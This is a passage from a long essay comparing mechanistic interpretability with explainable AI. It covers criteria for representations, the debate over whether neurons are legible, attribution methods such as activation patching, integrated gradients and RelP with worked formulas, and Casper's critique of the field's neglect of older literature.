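Ayonrinde and Jaburi set out three requirements, adapted from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, for saying that a model's activations represent a property. The activations must contain information about the property. The model must also use that information, so that removing it makes the model worse at its task. Third, it must be possible to make the model misrepresent the property. A successful probe finds a correlation, which meets only the first requirement. To test the third in a model that plays Othello, researchers would have to alter the activations for a square and see whether the model then chose moves as though a different piece were there. A probe that passed all these tests would have found a real representation in the network, but it would still not explain the whole process behind a move.

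SAE features are harder to classify because they belong to the SAE, not the model under study. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses an SAE assumes that the model represents concepts as directions and that few are active at once. If that assumption is wrong, the features may be convenient fictions. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's activations with the output of a leading SAE lowered a language model's performance to about that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The estimate relied on a rough extrapolation and concerned the SAEs of the time, but it suggests that those SAEs missed much of what the model was using.

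The Mary circuit does best because its attention heads are real parts of GPT-2, and Wang and colleagues intervened on them and reported a test that their circuit failed. That failure also shows that the causal account has gaps. Even if a circuit reproduced the model's behaviour perfectly, Ayonrinde and Jaburi would demand more of it than Wang and colleagues did. For them, an explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at every layer. By this standard, a correct account of one of the two review classifiers would be false of the other, although their outputs are the same.

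### Whether people can understand the mechanism

The definition presupposes that networks contain mechanisms to discover. In support, Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that networks often perform well on new inputs. To do so, a network must have learned regularities in its training data, so a description of its internal structure should be shorter than a list of everything it does. But a short description can be unintelligible. They note that a zip file doesn't obviously give anyone a better understanding than the original does. They also accept that networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb.

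MI therefore needs a further assumption, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory optimism. The weak form holds that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a certain broad class of intelligent systems, and the strong form holds that they can understand all of it. The principle would be false if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts", which humans could not come to understand through any amount of translation or teaching. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not argue that the principle is true, but they say that a convincing case against even the weak form should make MI researchers consider changing direction.

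Finding the right units would not guarantee that people could understand them. A discussion of *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that a network might work mainly with features represented as directions, yet people might still find those features very hard to understand. Kästner and Crook are more hopeful, because scientists invent new concepts all the time and biologists have learned to describe many unfamiliar systems.

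Chess provides a little evidence that humans can understand what AI learns. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) describes how Been Kim of Google DeepMind used puzzles to teach grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero, a chess-playing system. The grandmasters got better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested some explicit understanding, though it was hard to tell how complete it was. The physicist Mario Krenn, quoted in the same article, expects computers to find solutions in physics that physicists cannot understand, but he thinks other tools, perhaps including AI, could break those solutions down into manageable parts.

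Some safety research may not need people to understand the mechanism. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) outlines the Alignment Research Center's plan to detect structure as a model acquires it during training. An algorithm would then use this structure to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, even if the model had never failed that way in a test. Researchers have not yet built the whole system. If it works, it could meet much of Kästner and Crook's demand for safety without producing an explanation that a person could follow.

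### The dispute over legible neurons

In 2023 the Transformer Circuits Thread stated the prevailing view that neurons are not natural units for human understanding, because many respond to seemingly unrelated things. Nick Cammarata, who had worked with Olah on *Zoom In*, disputed this on 15 October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the AI start-up Goodfire. He argued that he and others had misread the evidence and that people can understand most neurons directly. If he is right, researchers can study the network's own parts, and it matters much less whether SAE features are real.

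Some of his evidence comes from InceptionV1, the image network in which he and Olah had studied a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer originally seemed interpretable. After he retrained the network with newer architectural improvements, keeping the same size and training data, he found 99–100% of them easy to interpret.

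Cammarata studied neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". He estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs, while he did not yet understand 2–4%. He thinks many apparently unrelated responses arise when a neuron's original job branches out. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis and acknowledges that his percentages depend on what counts as one job. Someone who counted "iy" and "do it yourself" as separate jobs would find fewer poles with one main job.

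The essay drew both excitement and criticism. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim That AI Models May Be Easier* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the outlook for interpretability. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports Nanda's objection that Cammarata uses "readable" too broadly.

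On 10 November, Goodfire published more detailed evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The paper studied a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, or "experts". When the researchers removed the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, though comparing with random text made the task easier. In a more demanding test, the researchers disabled a neuron and used its description to simulate its strong activations, which repaired 73% of the damage that a simulation could have repaired. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

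Shone and Dunlap (2026), who work outside Goodfire, supported part of the claim in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what neurons add to a model's output rather than at what makes them fire. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" for two unrelated prompts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

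Linsefors (2026) takes a middle position in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. She expects superposition in the residual stream (the shared set of numbers that a transformer's layers read from and add to) but not in the neurons these studies examined.

The number of neurons is a more serious problem for optimism about explaining models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need for each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The study did not test whether each neuron has one main function. Even if each does, nobody can keep 286,000 neurons in mind, so researchers would still have to find simpler patterns among them.

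Labelled neurons might also be of limited use for safety. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) compares Goodfire's results with MI's original aim of explaining and anticipating problematic behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A description that works well on ordinary text may miss what a neuron does in situations the text does not cover.

### Objections to the distinction

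Much of the research that people call mechanistic fails Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, including probes without interventions and possibly many SAE features. Their demand for a causal chain without gaps resembles the strict definition that would exclude most early MI work. They can reply that they are defining the field by its goal, and that unfinished work can still contribute to that goal. But they justify the model-level condition by saying that the field happened to settle on such explanations, and a historical accident cannot show that the separation is principled.

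The model-level condition also fits poorly with the argument from safety. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves observe that "only systems behave", and that an account of the network may explain little when the network works with tools or other AI agents. Kästner and Crook, who want to know how entire AI systems work, concede that MI cannot precisely predict what a system will do in every social setting.

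Christoph Molnar, who wrote the widely used textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, classifies most MI work as "model-specific interpretability", alongside other methods that depend on a model's architecture. On that classification, MI doesn't need a category separate from XAI. Kästner and Crook could accept his classification of the techniques, since they do not claim that MI has techniques of its own, but they would object that a catalogue of methods leaves out how researchers combine them.

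A third objection is that attribution makes causal claims too. Erasing a word and measuring the change in output is an experiment on the network, and Kästner and Crook agree that XAI can show which inputs were influential. But showing that something has an effect is different from showing how. A clinical trial can establish that a drug lowers blood pressure before anyone knows the mechanism, and knowing the mechanism does not replace the trial. This distinction is the most defensible form of the view that the two traditions answer different questions, though both still need to test their causal claims.

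It also keeps the people who use explanations within the scope of MI. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on what its user already understands and plans to do with it, since someone who needs a guarantee of safety requires more precision than someone making a rough adjustment. They recommend that MI researchers pay more attention to human-computer interaction and to what makes explanations accessible to different people. DARPA had made similar questions central to its XAI programme.

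## The view that both use the same techniques

In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that XAI and MI researchers ask different questions but largely use the same calculations to answer them. They compare feature attribution with component attribution, which scores internal parts of a network such as neurons or attention heads, and find three techniques in both. Perturbation changes a feature or component and measures the effect on the output. Gradient methods estimate that effect from the slope of the output. Linear approximation fits a weighted sum to the network's behaviour and uses the weights as scores. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the methods differ mainly in what they score, and they extend this classification to methods that score training examples.

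Their claim covers only component attribution, which they call a key branch of MI. The claim is easy to check there because the methods have formulas.

### Six matched pairs

Let M be the output of interest, such as the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Most of the methods compare the network's run on an input x, the clean run, with its run on a reference input x′. The reference is usually a baseline such as a black image in XAI, while in MI it is usually a "corrupted" prompt that differs from the clean one in a single detail, such as the Mary sentence with a third name in place of the second "John". One part of the input has the value xᵢ in the clean run and xᵢ′ in the reference run, and one component has the activation a in the clean run and a′ in the reference run. Every formula below estimates how much of M depends on the clean value, although some papers use the opposite sign.

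| Pair | Score of an input part | Score of a component |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion and activation patching | M(x) − M(x with xᵢ set to xᵢ′) | M(x) − M(x with a set to a′) |
| Gradient × input and attribution patching | (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∂M/∂xᵢ, taken at x | (a − a′) · ∂M/∂a, taken at x |
| Integrated gradients and EAP-IG | (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · average of ∂M/∂xᵢ at x′ + (k/m)(x − x′), for k = 1 to m | (a − a′) · average of ∂M/∂r at x′ + (k/m)(x − x′), for k = 1 to m |
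| SHAP and Neuron Shapley | (1/d) · sum over groups S of [v(S with i) − v(S)] / C(d − 1, s) | The same, with components as the members of S |
| LIME and COAR | The weights w that minimise the sum of π(z) · [M(z) − w₀ − w·z]² | The weights w that minimise the sum of [M(z) − w₀ − w·z]² |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation and RelP | xᵢ · ρᵢ | (a − a′) · ρ |

Occlusion and activation patching are the same experiment at different points in the network. For occlusion, Zeiler and Fergus cover part of an image with a grey square, while for activation patching, an MI researcher overwrites an activation. Scoring each image region or activation takes a separate run of the network, which soon requires too much computation. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 connections between the components of GPT-2 small. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*,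 count 2.7 billion neuron activations when Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, processes a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

Gradient × input and attribution patching avoid the extra runs by assuming that the output changes linearly. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, needs only two forward passes and one backward pass to score every component for a pair of prompts. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores the connections between components. It multiplies the change in one component's output by the gradient at the input of the component that receives it. Hanna and colleagues compare this formula with gradient × input and call the two "essentially identical".

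EAP-IG scores a network's connections by averaging gradients along a path, as integrated gradients does for input features. It moves the input in a straight line from the corrupted prompt to the clean one and recomputes the activations at each step. An alternative method that interpolates each activation separately performed about as well but takes longer in deep networks.

In the Shapley formula, d is the number of players, S is a group that leaves out player i, s is the size of S, and C(d − 1, s) is the number of such groups of size s. v(S) is the output when only the members of S are present. Zhang and colleagues omit the factor 1/d, so the scores in their version add up to d times the correct total. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small can form more than 10⁴³ groups, so Neuron Shapley samples some of them and focuses on finding the neurons with large scores.

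Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) introduced COAR, which applies LIME's procedure to components, in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*. In both formulas the list z has a 1 for each part present and a 0 for each part absent, and π(z) is LIME's weighting towards copies close to the original. Instead of using this weighting, COAR switches off a small fixed share of the components each time. For an image classifier with 2,306 components, they disabled a random 10%, recorded the output, and repeated this 50,000 times for each image. For a vision transformer with 82,944 components, they disabled 5% and used 200,000 repetitions. The fitted sum's predictions for new random ablations correlated better with the real effects than those of four alternatives, two of which they had adapted from integrated gradients. The weighted sum worked well even though the networks are far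 from linear.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and works backwards, dividing each unit's share of the credit among the units that feed into it so that the total stays the same. Each input's score is its value times a coefficient, ρ. In *RelP* (2025), Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues use this coefficient in place of the gradient in attribution patching. The coefficient depends on a rule for each type of layer. For layer normalisation, which keeps activations at a standard size, one rule treats the scaling factor as a constant. With the simplest rules, LRP is hardly a separate technique, since a common version gives the same scores as gradient × input in a network of ReLU units (defined below) with no constant terms and a baseline of zero.

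Users of both kinds of method face the same decisions because the formulas match. Sarpong and Commey organise feature attribution around five decisions: what it means for a feature to be absent, what baseline to compare the input with, which path to take between the baseline and the input, which altered inputs to sample, and what quantity to conserve when moving backwards through the network. Their survey leaves out MI, but the same decisions arise in MI. A user of COAR must decide how to ablate a component, a user of EAP-IG must choose a path, and a user of RelP must choose the propagation rules.

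The same arithmetic can still support different causal claims. If a bank's model raises an applicant's score when someone changes the income on her form, that shows how the model responds to its input. It does not show what would happen if she earned more, because her savings and debts would probably change too. Sarpong and Commey warn that attributions support causal claims about features only under assumptions about how the data arise, and that researchers rarely state these assumptions. This problem is smaller for a researcher who patches an attention head, because the network is the whole system of interest and its connections are known.

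Some of the matches that Zhang and colleagues propose are looser. Their table pairs integrated gradients with a version of attribution patching that scores paths, though they acknowledge that the two methods define paths differently. In integrated gradients, a path is a series of blended inputs, while in patching it is a route through the network's components. The table omits a closer counterpart, EAP-IG, which Hanna and colleagues had published the year before. The case for shared techniques is therefore stronger than the table suggests.

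### A unit whose gradient is zero

A small example shows how closely the techniques match. Suppose a unit h has the value 2 on the clean run and 0 on the corrupted run, and the output is 1 − ReLU(1 − h), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output rises with h until h reaches 1, then stays at 1.

| Method | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | Output at h = 2 minus output at h = 0: 1 − 0 | 1 |
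| Gradient at the clean value, h = 2 | 2 × 0 | 0 |
| Gradient at the corrupted value, h = 0 | 2 × 1 | 2 |
| Average gradient from h = 0 to h = 2 | 2 × 0.5 | 1 |

Exact patching gives the true effect, 1. At h = 2 the output has already levelled off, so the gradient is zero and attribution patching makes the unit look irrelevant. At h = 0 the output is still rising, and attribution patching makes the unit look twice as important as it is. Averaging the gradient along the path gives the right answer because the slope is 1 for half the distance and 0 for the other half.

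If h is instead the brightness of a pixel, with a black image as the baseline, exact patching becomes occlusion, attribution patching becomes gradient × input, and the average becomes integrated gradients, but the numbers in the table stay the same. Sundararajan and colleagues used this function with these two values in 2017 to argue for integrated gradients, and their h was an input.

In practice, researchers approximate the average with a few steps. With five steps, the gradients at h = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2 are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which gives a score of 0.8.

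Kramár and colleagues found this problem, saturation, in the attention heads of real language models. When a head already gives almost all its attention to one word, a small change makes little difference, so the gradient is close to zero even if a large change would redirect the head completely. They chose a different remedy, which is to calculate the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. The equivalent for the toy unit is to calculate the ReLU exactly, which also gives a score of 1.

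Kramár and colleagues identified a second problem, cancellation. Suppose a component raises the output by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later components, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate falls to 0.01, and a researcher may overlook the component. To prevent this, they repeat the calculation once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the results. The two changes together make up their improved method, AtP*. Cancellation can also occur with pixels, since a pixel affects the output by many routes too.

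Hanna and colleagues, who also published in March 2024, took their solution to the zero-gradient problem directly from integrated gradients. Kramár and colleagues cite neither integrated gradients nor the saliency literature, and trace their approximation to research on pruning, which removes unimportant parts of a network to make it smaller.

Some other borrowed methods do not fix saturation. RelP would also give the toy unit a score of zero, because for a ReLU the usual LRP rule produces the same coefficient as the gradient. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) corrects attribution patching with the second derivative, which measures how the slope is changing. At h = 2 the slope and the second derivative are both zero, so the corrected score is still zero. The paper's error bounds also assume a smooth function, and a ReLU has a corner. Another version of the correction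 takes several steps between the two values, and with five steps it gives 0.8, the same as integrated gradients.

### What circuit researchers gained

Hanna and colleagues compared EAP with EAP-IG on six tasks for GPT-2 small, including the Mary sentence, making a verb agree with its subject, and naming the country of a capital city. For each task they scored every connection and used the scores to assemble circuits of between 30 and 2,000 connections. They ran the model with the activations on all other connections replaced by those from the corrupted run. A circuit scored 1 if it did the task as well as the whole model, and 0 if it did no better than the model on corrupted prompts.

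EAP-IG, with five steps, equalled or beat EAP on every task. On capital cities, it scored at least 0.2 higher at every circuit size. On verb agreement, EAP failed completely with fewer than 1,000 connections, partly because many of the attention heads it selected had no inputs left in the circuit. When Hanna and colleagues removed these heads, nothing remained of the circuits with 100 and 200 connections. Exact patching still did better than both gradient methods on the Mary sentence, where it soon passed 0.8 while they levelled off at about 0.6.

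The evidence is mixed on whether EAP-IG outperforms EAP because its scores are closer to the true effects, as the toy example suggests. Its scores correlated better with exact patching, at above 0.8 on all six tasks, but its total error was not consistently smaller. EAP came closer to exact patching's ranking of all connections, while EAP-IG was better at identifying the top fifty or so, which matter most for a small circuit.

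EAP cannot work when researchers measure the effect of patching by how far the model's output probabilities move from their normal values, as they often do. On the clean run that distance is zero, the lowest it can be, so the gradient is zero for every connection. EAP-IG avoids the problem because it also takes gradients at blended inputs.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on 100 pairs of prompts like the Mary sentence in eight language models. They measured how well its scores correlated with those from exact patching, where 1 is perfect agreement. They scored the outputs of the attention layers, the outputs of the MLP layers (which process each position in the text separately), and the residual stream. The table shows results for four of the eight models, rounded to two decimal places. Each cell lists attribution patching first and RelP second.

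| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |

RelP did better than attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons across all eight models, and it takes no more computation. Its advantage was largest for the MLP layers of the GPT-2 models, where the plain gradient was sometimes useless. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, RelP still agreed only moderately with exact patching. All these results come from one task with simple templates.

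In a second experiment, on verb agreement in the small model Pythia-70M, RelP found circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, which needed ten steps. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues present this as evidence that feature attribution methods are useful in MI. Their team included researchers from both fields, among them Nanda.

Zhang and colleagues predicted gains of this kind. Their table has empty cells where a technique exists for inputs but not for components, and they recommended filling them. One such technique was second-order gradients, which Zhang and Wang have since applied to components. They tested GPT-2 on the Mary task and measured the error in the scores of the five most important components as a share of the range of true effects. Attribution patching had an error of 18.1%, which their one-step correction reduced to 12.0% and their five-step version to 3.0%.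 Integrated gradients reached 3.3% with the same amount of compute as the five-step version. Attribution patching also ranked one head in the Mary circuit 27th when it was seventh by true effect, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

The correction can increase the error. In Pythia-410M, the one-step version raised it from 22.3% to 47.5% because the swap changed the activations too much for a local estimate to work, though five steps lowered it to 18.0%. The method is most useful in larger models. On the Mary task in Llama-3.1-8B, five steps cut the error from 19.8% to 3.5%, whereas applying integrated gradients to each head would have taken about 25 days on a single graphics processor.

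Copying a method across was not enough to fill a cell in the table. Zhang and Wang also tried Integrated Hessians, a second-order method for inputs, but it did worse than their five-step correction on all nine tasks where they could compare the two. Its inventors designed it to measure interactions between features, and it gives the second-order term half the weight needed to correct the error.

*Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026), a study of cross-layer transcoders, gives a more cautious picture. A cross-layer transcoder replaces part of a language model. Like an SAE, it uses a few active features at a time, but each feature can write directly to several later layers. The paper adapts attribution patching to these features. For each feature, the adapted method multiplies the change in activation by what the feature writes to a later layer and by the gradient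 there, then adds up the results over all the layers the feature writes to. The paper also adapts RelP for comparison.

They then kept only the highest-scoring features and measured how far the transcoder's predictions diverged from the original model's. For Llama-3.2-1B on sentences like the Mary one, keeping the 200 most active features per prompt gave a divergence of 1.32. Choosing features by gradient score reduced this to 0.85, and choosing them by RelP reduced it to 0.87, so RelP no longer had an advantage over the gradient. With only 50 features, the gradient method recovered 27% of the model's preference for the right name, while RelP recovered 15%. The results varied widely between prompts, and neither method recovered half of the preference even with 200 features.

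### What a score leaves out

A person looking at a map that highlights the pixels of a dog's ear can recognize the ear, but a high score for an attention head doesn't tell them what the head does. COAR can predict the effect of disabling thousands of components, but it doesn't describe what any of them does. Shah and colleagues intended this. They observe that a network's full computation is a correct but unsatisfying answer to how its parts combine, and they wanted a simpler one.

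Scores can be useful even without descriptions of what the components represent. Shah and colleagues used their scores to choose which components to disable, which made a model more robust to misleading written labels like the one that caused CLIP's mistake with the apple. But the scores alone would not have explained why a picture of a thing and its written name have the same effect.

Chen and colleagues treat choosing features and describing them as separate tasks. They use attribution to choose features, have a language model describe each one, and then test the descriptions separately. Attribution saves money by reducing the number of features that need a description, but it contributes nothing to the descriptions.

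A list of scores also gives little information about how components work together. If two features have an effect only in combination, scoring each separately can miss both. Chen and colleagues therefore measure "synergy", the effect of restoring two features together minus the effects of restoring each alone. For features just below the cut-off, they add a bonus for synergy with those already selected. On Llama-3.2-1B, the bonus reduced the divergence from 1.33 to 1.22 when they kept 50 features, about as good as keeping 75 without it. It made no difference with 200 features.

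Feature attribution also has measures of interaction, including Integrated Hessians and extensions of the Shapley value, so this limit applies to simple scores, not to XAI as a whole. But a synergy score shows only that the effect of each feature depends on the other, not what the two do together.

Components also differ from inputs because they come one after another. Suppose the unit h in the toy example passes its value to a second unit, k, which determines the output. Patching either unit has an effect of 1, so the two scores add up to 2 although the output changed by only 1. Integrated gradients over the inputs would add up correctly. Neuron Shapley fixes the total by giving h and k a score of ½ each, but it would give the same scores to two units that work side by side and are both needed. The scores therefore don't show whether one unit feeds into the other or the two work in parallel,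 which is what a circuit diagram is for. EAP recovers some of this structure by scoring the connections between units.

Hanna and colleagues found a practical example of the same limit. They compared their circuit for naming a capital city's country with one for naming a category, such as "gems" for diamonds. Of all the components in either circuit, 58% were in both. The category circuit scored 0.61 on the capital-city task, but the capital-city circuit scored only 0.2 on the category task. The category circuit was much larger, which probably explains part of the difference. A large overlap in important components is still weak evidence that the model handles two tasks in the same way.

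Zhang and colleagues exclude sparse autoencoders (SAEs) from the scheme because an SAE learns new components instead of scoring those a network already has, though they note that researchers can score an SAE's features afterwards. The exclusion is reasonable, but it leaves one of MI's main techniques out of the comparison.

In the verb agreement experiment by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, changing the units from neurons to SAE features made a much larger difference than changing the attribution method from integrated gradients to RelP. About 100 SAE features accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. However, the SAE circuits also included terms for whatever the SAE failed to reproduce, and removing these terms from the residual stream severely damaged performance.

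Full reverse engineering also goes beyond the shared formulas. Hanna and colleagues describe most circuit studies as having two steps, in which researchers first find the important components and connections and then work out what each component does. The shared formulas belong to the first step. Olah and colleagues tested an account of how a curve detector works by setting its weights by hand, and none of the six pairs includes a counterpart to that test.

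### The objections Zhang and colleagues consider

Zhang and colleagues discuss the view that the fields have benefited from developing separately and should continue to do so. Each field has its own aims and habits, and its own useful comparisons with methods outside attribution. Researchers who score inputs may want to compare their results with a model that is interpretable from the start, while those who score components may want to compare theirs with pruning. Zhang and colleagues accept these advantages but do not think they count strongly against a unified view, which they expect to inspire new research. The work on RelP and second-order corrections supports that expectation.

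They also accept that their three techniques do not cover every method, but reply that they cover most representative ones and that some older classifications do not extend to all kinds of attribution. For instance, dividing methods into model-agnostic and model-specific is of little use for component attribution, where every method depends on the parts of a particular model.

The third view comes from Saphra and Wiegreffe, who describe how communities came to use the same words differently. Zhang and colleagues argue that this account agrees with their own, because Saphra and Wiegreffe treat the differences as matters of history and commitment rather than method. The two accounts are compatible, but the formulas are better evidence that the techniques are the same, since a history of how the communities formed cannot show this.

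Zhang and colleagues look for a deeper unification than shared formulas. Earlier work had shown that eight feature attribution methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients, fit a simple linear model to the network near one input. They differ only in what counts as near and how they measure the fit. Zhang and colleagues suggest that component attribution might work the same way, with components in place of input features. COAR clearly does, since it fits a linear model to the effects of ablating components, but they offer the general claim only as a hypothesis.

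They do not address the objection that even an accurate score does not by itself explain a mechanism. Kästner and Crook, who think MI is distinctive in how it combines methods, could accept all six pairs and still raise this objection.

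## The view that the divide is social, and the evidence of neglect

If XAI and MI researchers use the same formulas, perhaps they remain separate because they don't read each other's work. On this view, the two traditions differ mainly in who funds them, where they publish and whom they cite, and the result is duplicated work. Saphra and Wiegreffe explain the split between MI and NLP interpretability this way. There is much less evidence that the same explanation holds for XAI as a whole, and for feature attribution in particular.

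### Casper's case against isolation

Stephen Casper set out the complaint in detail in *EIS V: Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* (2023), a post in the twelve-part Engineer's Interpretability Sequence. Casper, who works on interpretability himself, was criticising what he called the AI safety interpretability community, which largely overlaps with the MI community.

According to Casper, a few institutions do most of this community's research, and personal relationships and the AI Alignment Forum connect its members. He had often heard members advise junior researchers to start projects rather than spend much time reading, and had also heard them contrast MI with "traditional interpretability", a label he found somewhat pejorative. As a rough measure of what they were missing, he cited a survey of research on networks' internals that he had helped to write. Only one of its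 21 subsections was about circuits, and only four relied heavily on work from the safety community.

That count depends on how the survey divided the literature, and the rest of the evidence is one person's testimony. But Casper knew the community well, and he thanked Olah and Nanda for discussing the subject with him.

He mostly wanted his colleagues to read other parts of machine learning and computer science, not to defend feature attribution. He agreed that some older approaches to interpretability were unproductive, and he devoted another post in the series to the problems with saliency methods. His examples therefore show that MI researchers neglected related fields, but not that neglecting XAI in particular hurt their work.

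### Superposition and disentanglement

Casper's longest example concerns neurons that respond to several unrelated things. In 2012 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called this kind of mixing "entanglement", and a large literature on disentangling neurons followed. In 2016 Arora and colleagues used "polysemous" and "superposition" to describe how a single list of numbers can represent a word with several meanings. Olah and colleagues used the terms "polysemantic" and "superposition" in *Zoom In* in 2020, when "entanglement" was still the more standard term. Casper found that they mentioned the entanglement literature once, without a citation.

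Casper made a similar complaint about the softmax linear unit, a remedy that Anthropic researchers proposed in 2022. It reduces the mixing by making the neurons in a layer compete to be active. This kind of competition, known as lateral inhibition, was already familiar, and the 2012 image network AlexNet used a form of it. He thought the paper's thin discussion of earlier work made the technique look newer than it was.

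Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, questioned this account when he interviewed Casper. Filan pointed out that one of the original MI papers does discuss disentanglement, and that the softmax paper itself lists lateral inhibition as a possible remedy. Casper agreed that the citations exist, but said the wider community had paid a lot of attention to this technique and too little to similar ones from elsewhere. This claim is weaker than the one in his post, and more plausible. He said it applied to him too, since nobody can read everything.

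Entanglement and superposition also differ more than the post suggests. In the interview, Casper described entanglement as the lack of a one-to-one match between neurons and concepts. By his definition, a layer is in superposition when the directions that represent its concepts are not all at right angles to each other, so they interfere.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents "cat" as (1, 1) and "car" as (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both concepts, so the layer is entangled. It is not in superposition, because the two directions are at right angles (1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0) and rotating the axes would give each concept its own neuron. If the layer also has to represent "dog", it is in superposition, because a plane has room for only two directions at right angles and no rotation will separate all three concepts.

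MI researchers used sparse autoencoders for the harder case. Barez and colleagues trace this method to decades of work on sparse coding and dictionary learning, so MI researchers were drawing on one older literature while paying little attention to another.

### Circuits and program synthesis

Casper's other main example concerns circuit research, which involves two tasks. Researchers must propose an algorithm that the network might be running, such as "find the names, drop the one that repeats and output the other", and then test whether the network runs it. Casper thought testing was manageable but proposing algorithms was very hard, because it amounts to writing programs automatically.

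Computer scientists already study ways of doing this. Deriving a program from a description of the task is called program synthesis, and deriving it from examples of inputs and outputs is called program induction. Deriving it from the network's weights is like translating between programming languages. Textbooks cover these problems, which become very difficult as the programs grow. Casper concluded that MI researchers had succeeded by choosing tasks so simple that a person could guess the program, and that these successes were little evidence that the approach would work on harder tasks. He recommended automating the guesswork, starting from existing methods that extract decision trees from networks or rewrite networks in small special-purpose languages. He admitted that those methods had not scaled well either.

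One reader replied on the forum that the connection was "possible but far from obvious" and that "reinventing" was much too strong a word. The reader thought that understanding small mechanisms can prove useful in unpredictable ways, and that toy problems have often led scientists to theories that work on real ones. Filan added that an MI researcher has the task, the examples and the weights all at once. Casper agreed that this helps in practice, but he knew of no theoretical reason why it would make the problem easy.

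Casper showed that MI researchers had overlooked a warning about how hard their problem might be, but he did not show that they had rebuilt the methods of program synthesis. Part of that warning is now out of date, because it relied on the limited success of language models at translating code, and the models have improved enormously since 2023. Some MI researchers have since taken an interest in the methods he recommended. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) end their review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, with neurosymbolic AI, which they hope can turn a network's representations into logical rules that a computer can execute.

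### Whether reinvention does harm

Another reader strongly downvoted Casper's post, arguing that reframing and reinventing ideas is valuable. Casper, who posts as scasper, accepted that some reframing is productive but asked what anyone had gained from the separate vocabulary of superposition. He wrote that the difference in terms had confused and limited him, and that research on disentanglement had produced useful methods that the safety community lacked. In the interview with Filan, he offered a better argument for the other side. He said that Turing machines and the lambda calculus are equivalent ways of defining computation, but computer scientists arguably learned more by studying both.

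The history of attribution patching supports both positions. Hanna and colleagues borrowed their solution to the zero-gradient problem from integrated gradients, while Kramár and colleagues, who cited none of that literature, found a different solution. Wider reading might have alerted Kramár and colleagues to the problem sooner, but it might also have led them to adopt integrated gradients without looking for an alternative.

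A third reader suggested a case that looks more like duplicated work. The safety community had developed causal scrubbing, a method for testing whether a proposed algorithm explains a network's behaviour. Geiger, Icard and Potts had been publishing on a closely related idea, causal abstraction, since 2020. Causal abstraction involves testing whether changing a part of a simple model has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. If it does, the simple model can stand in for the network.

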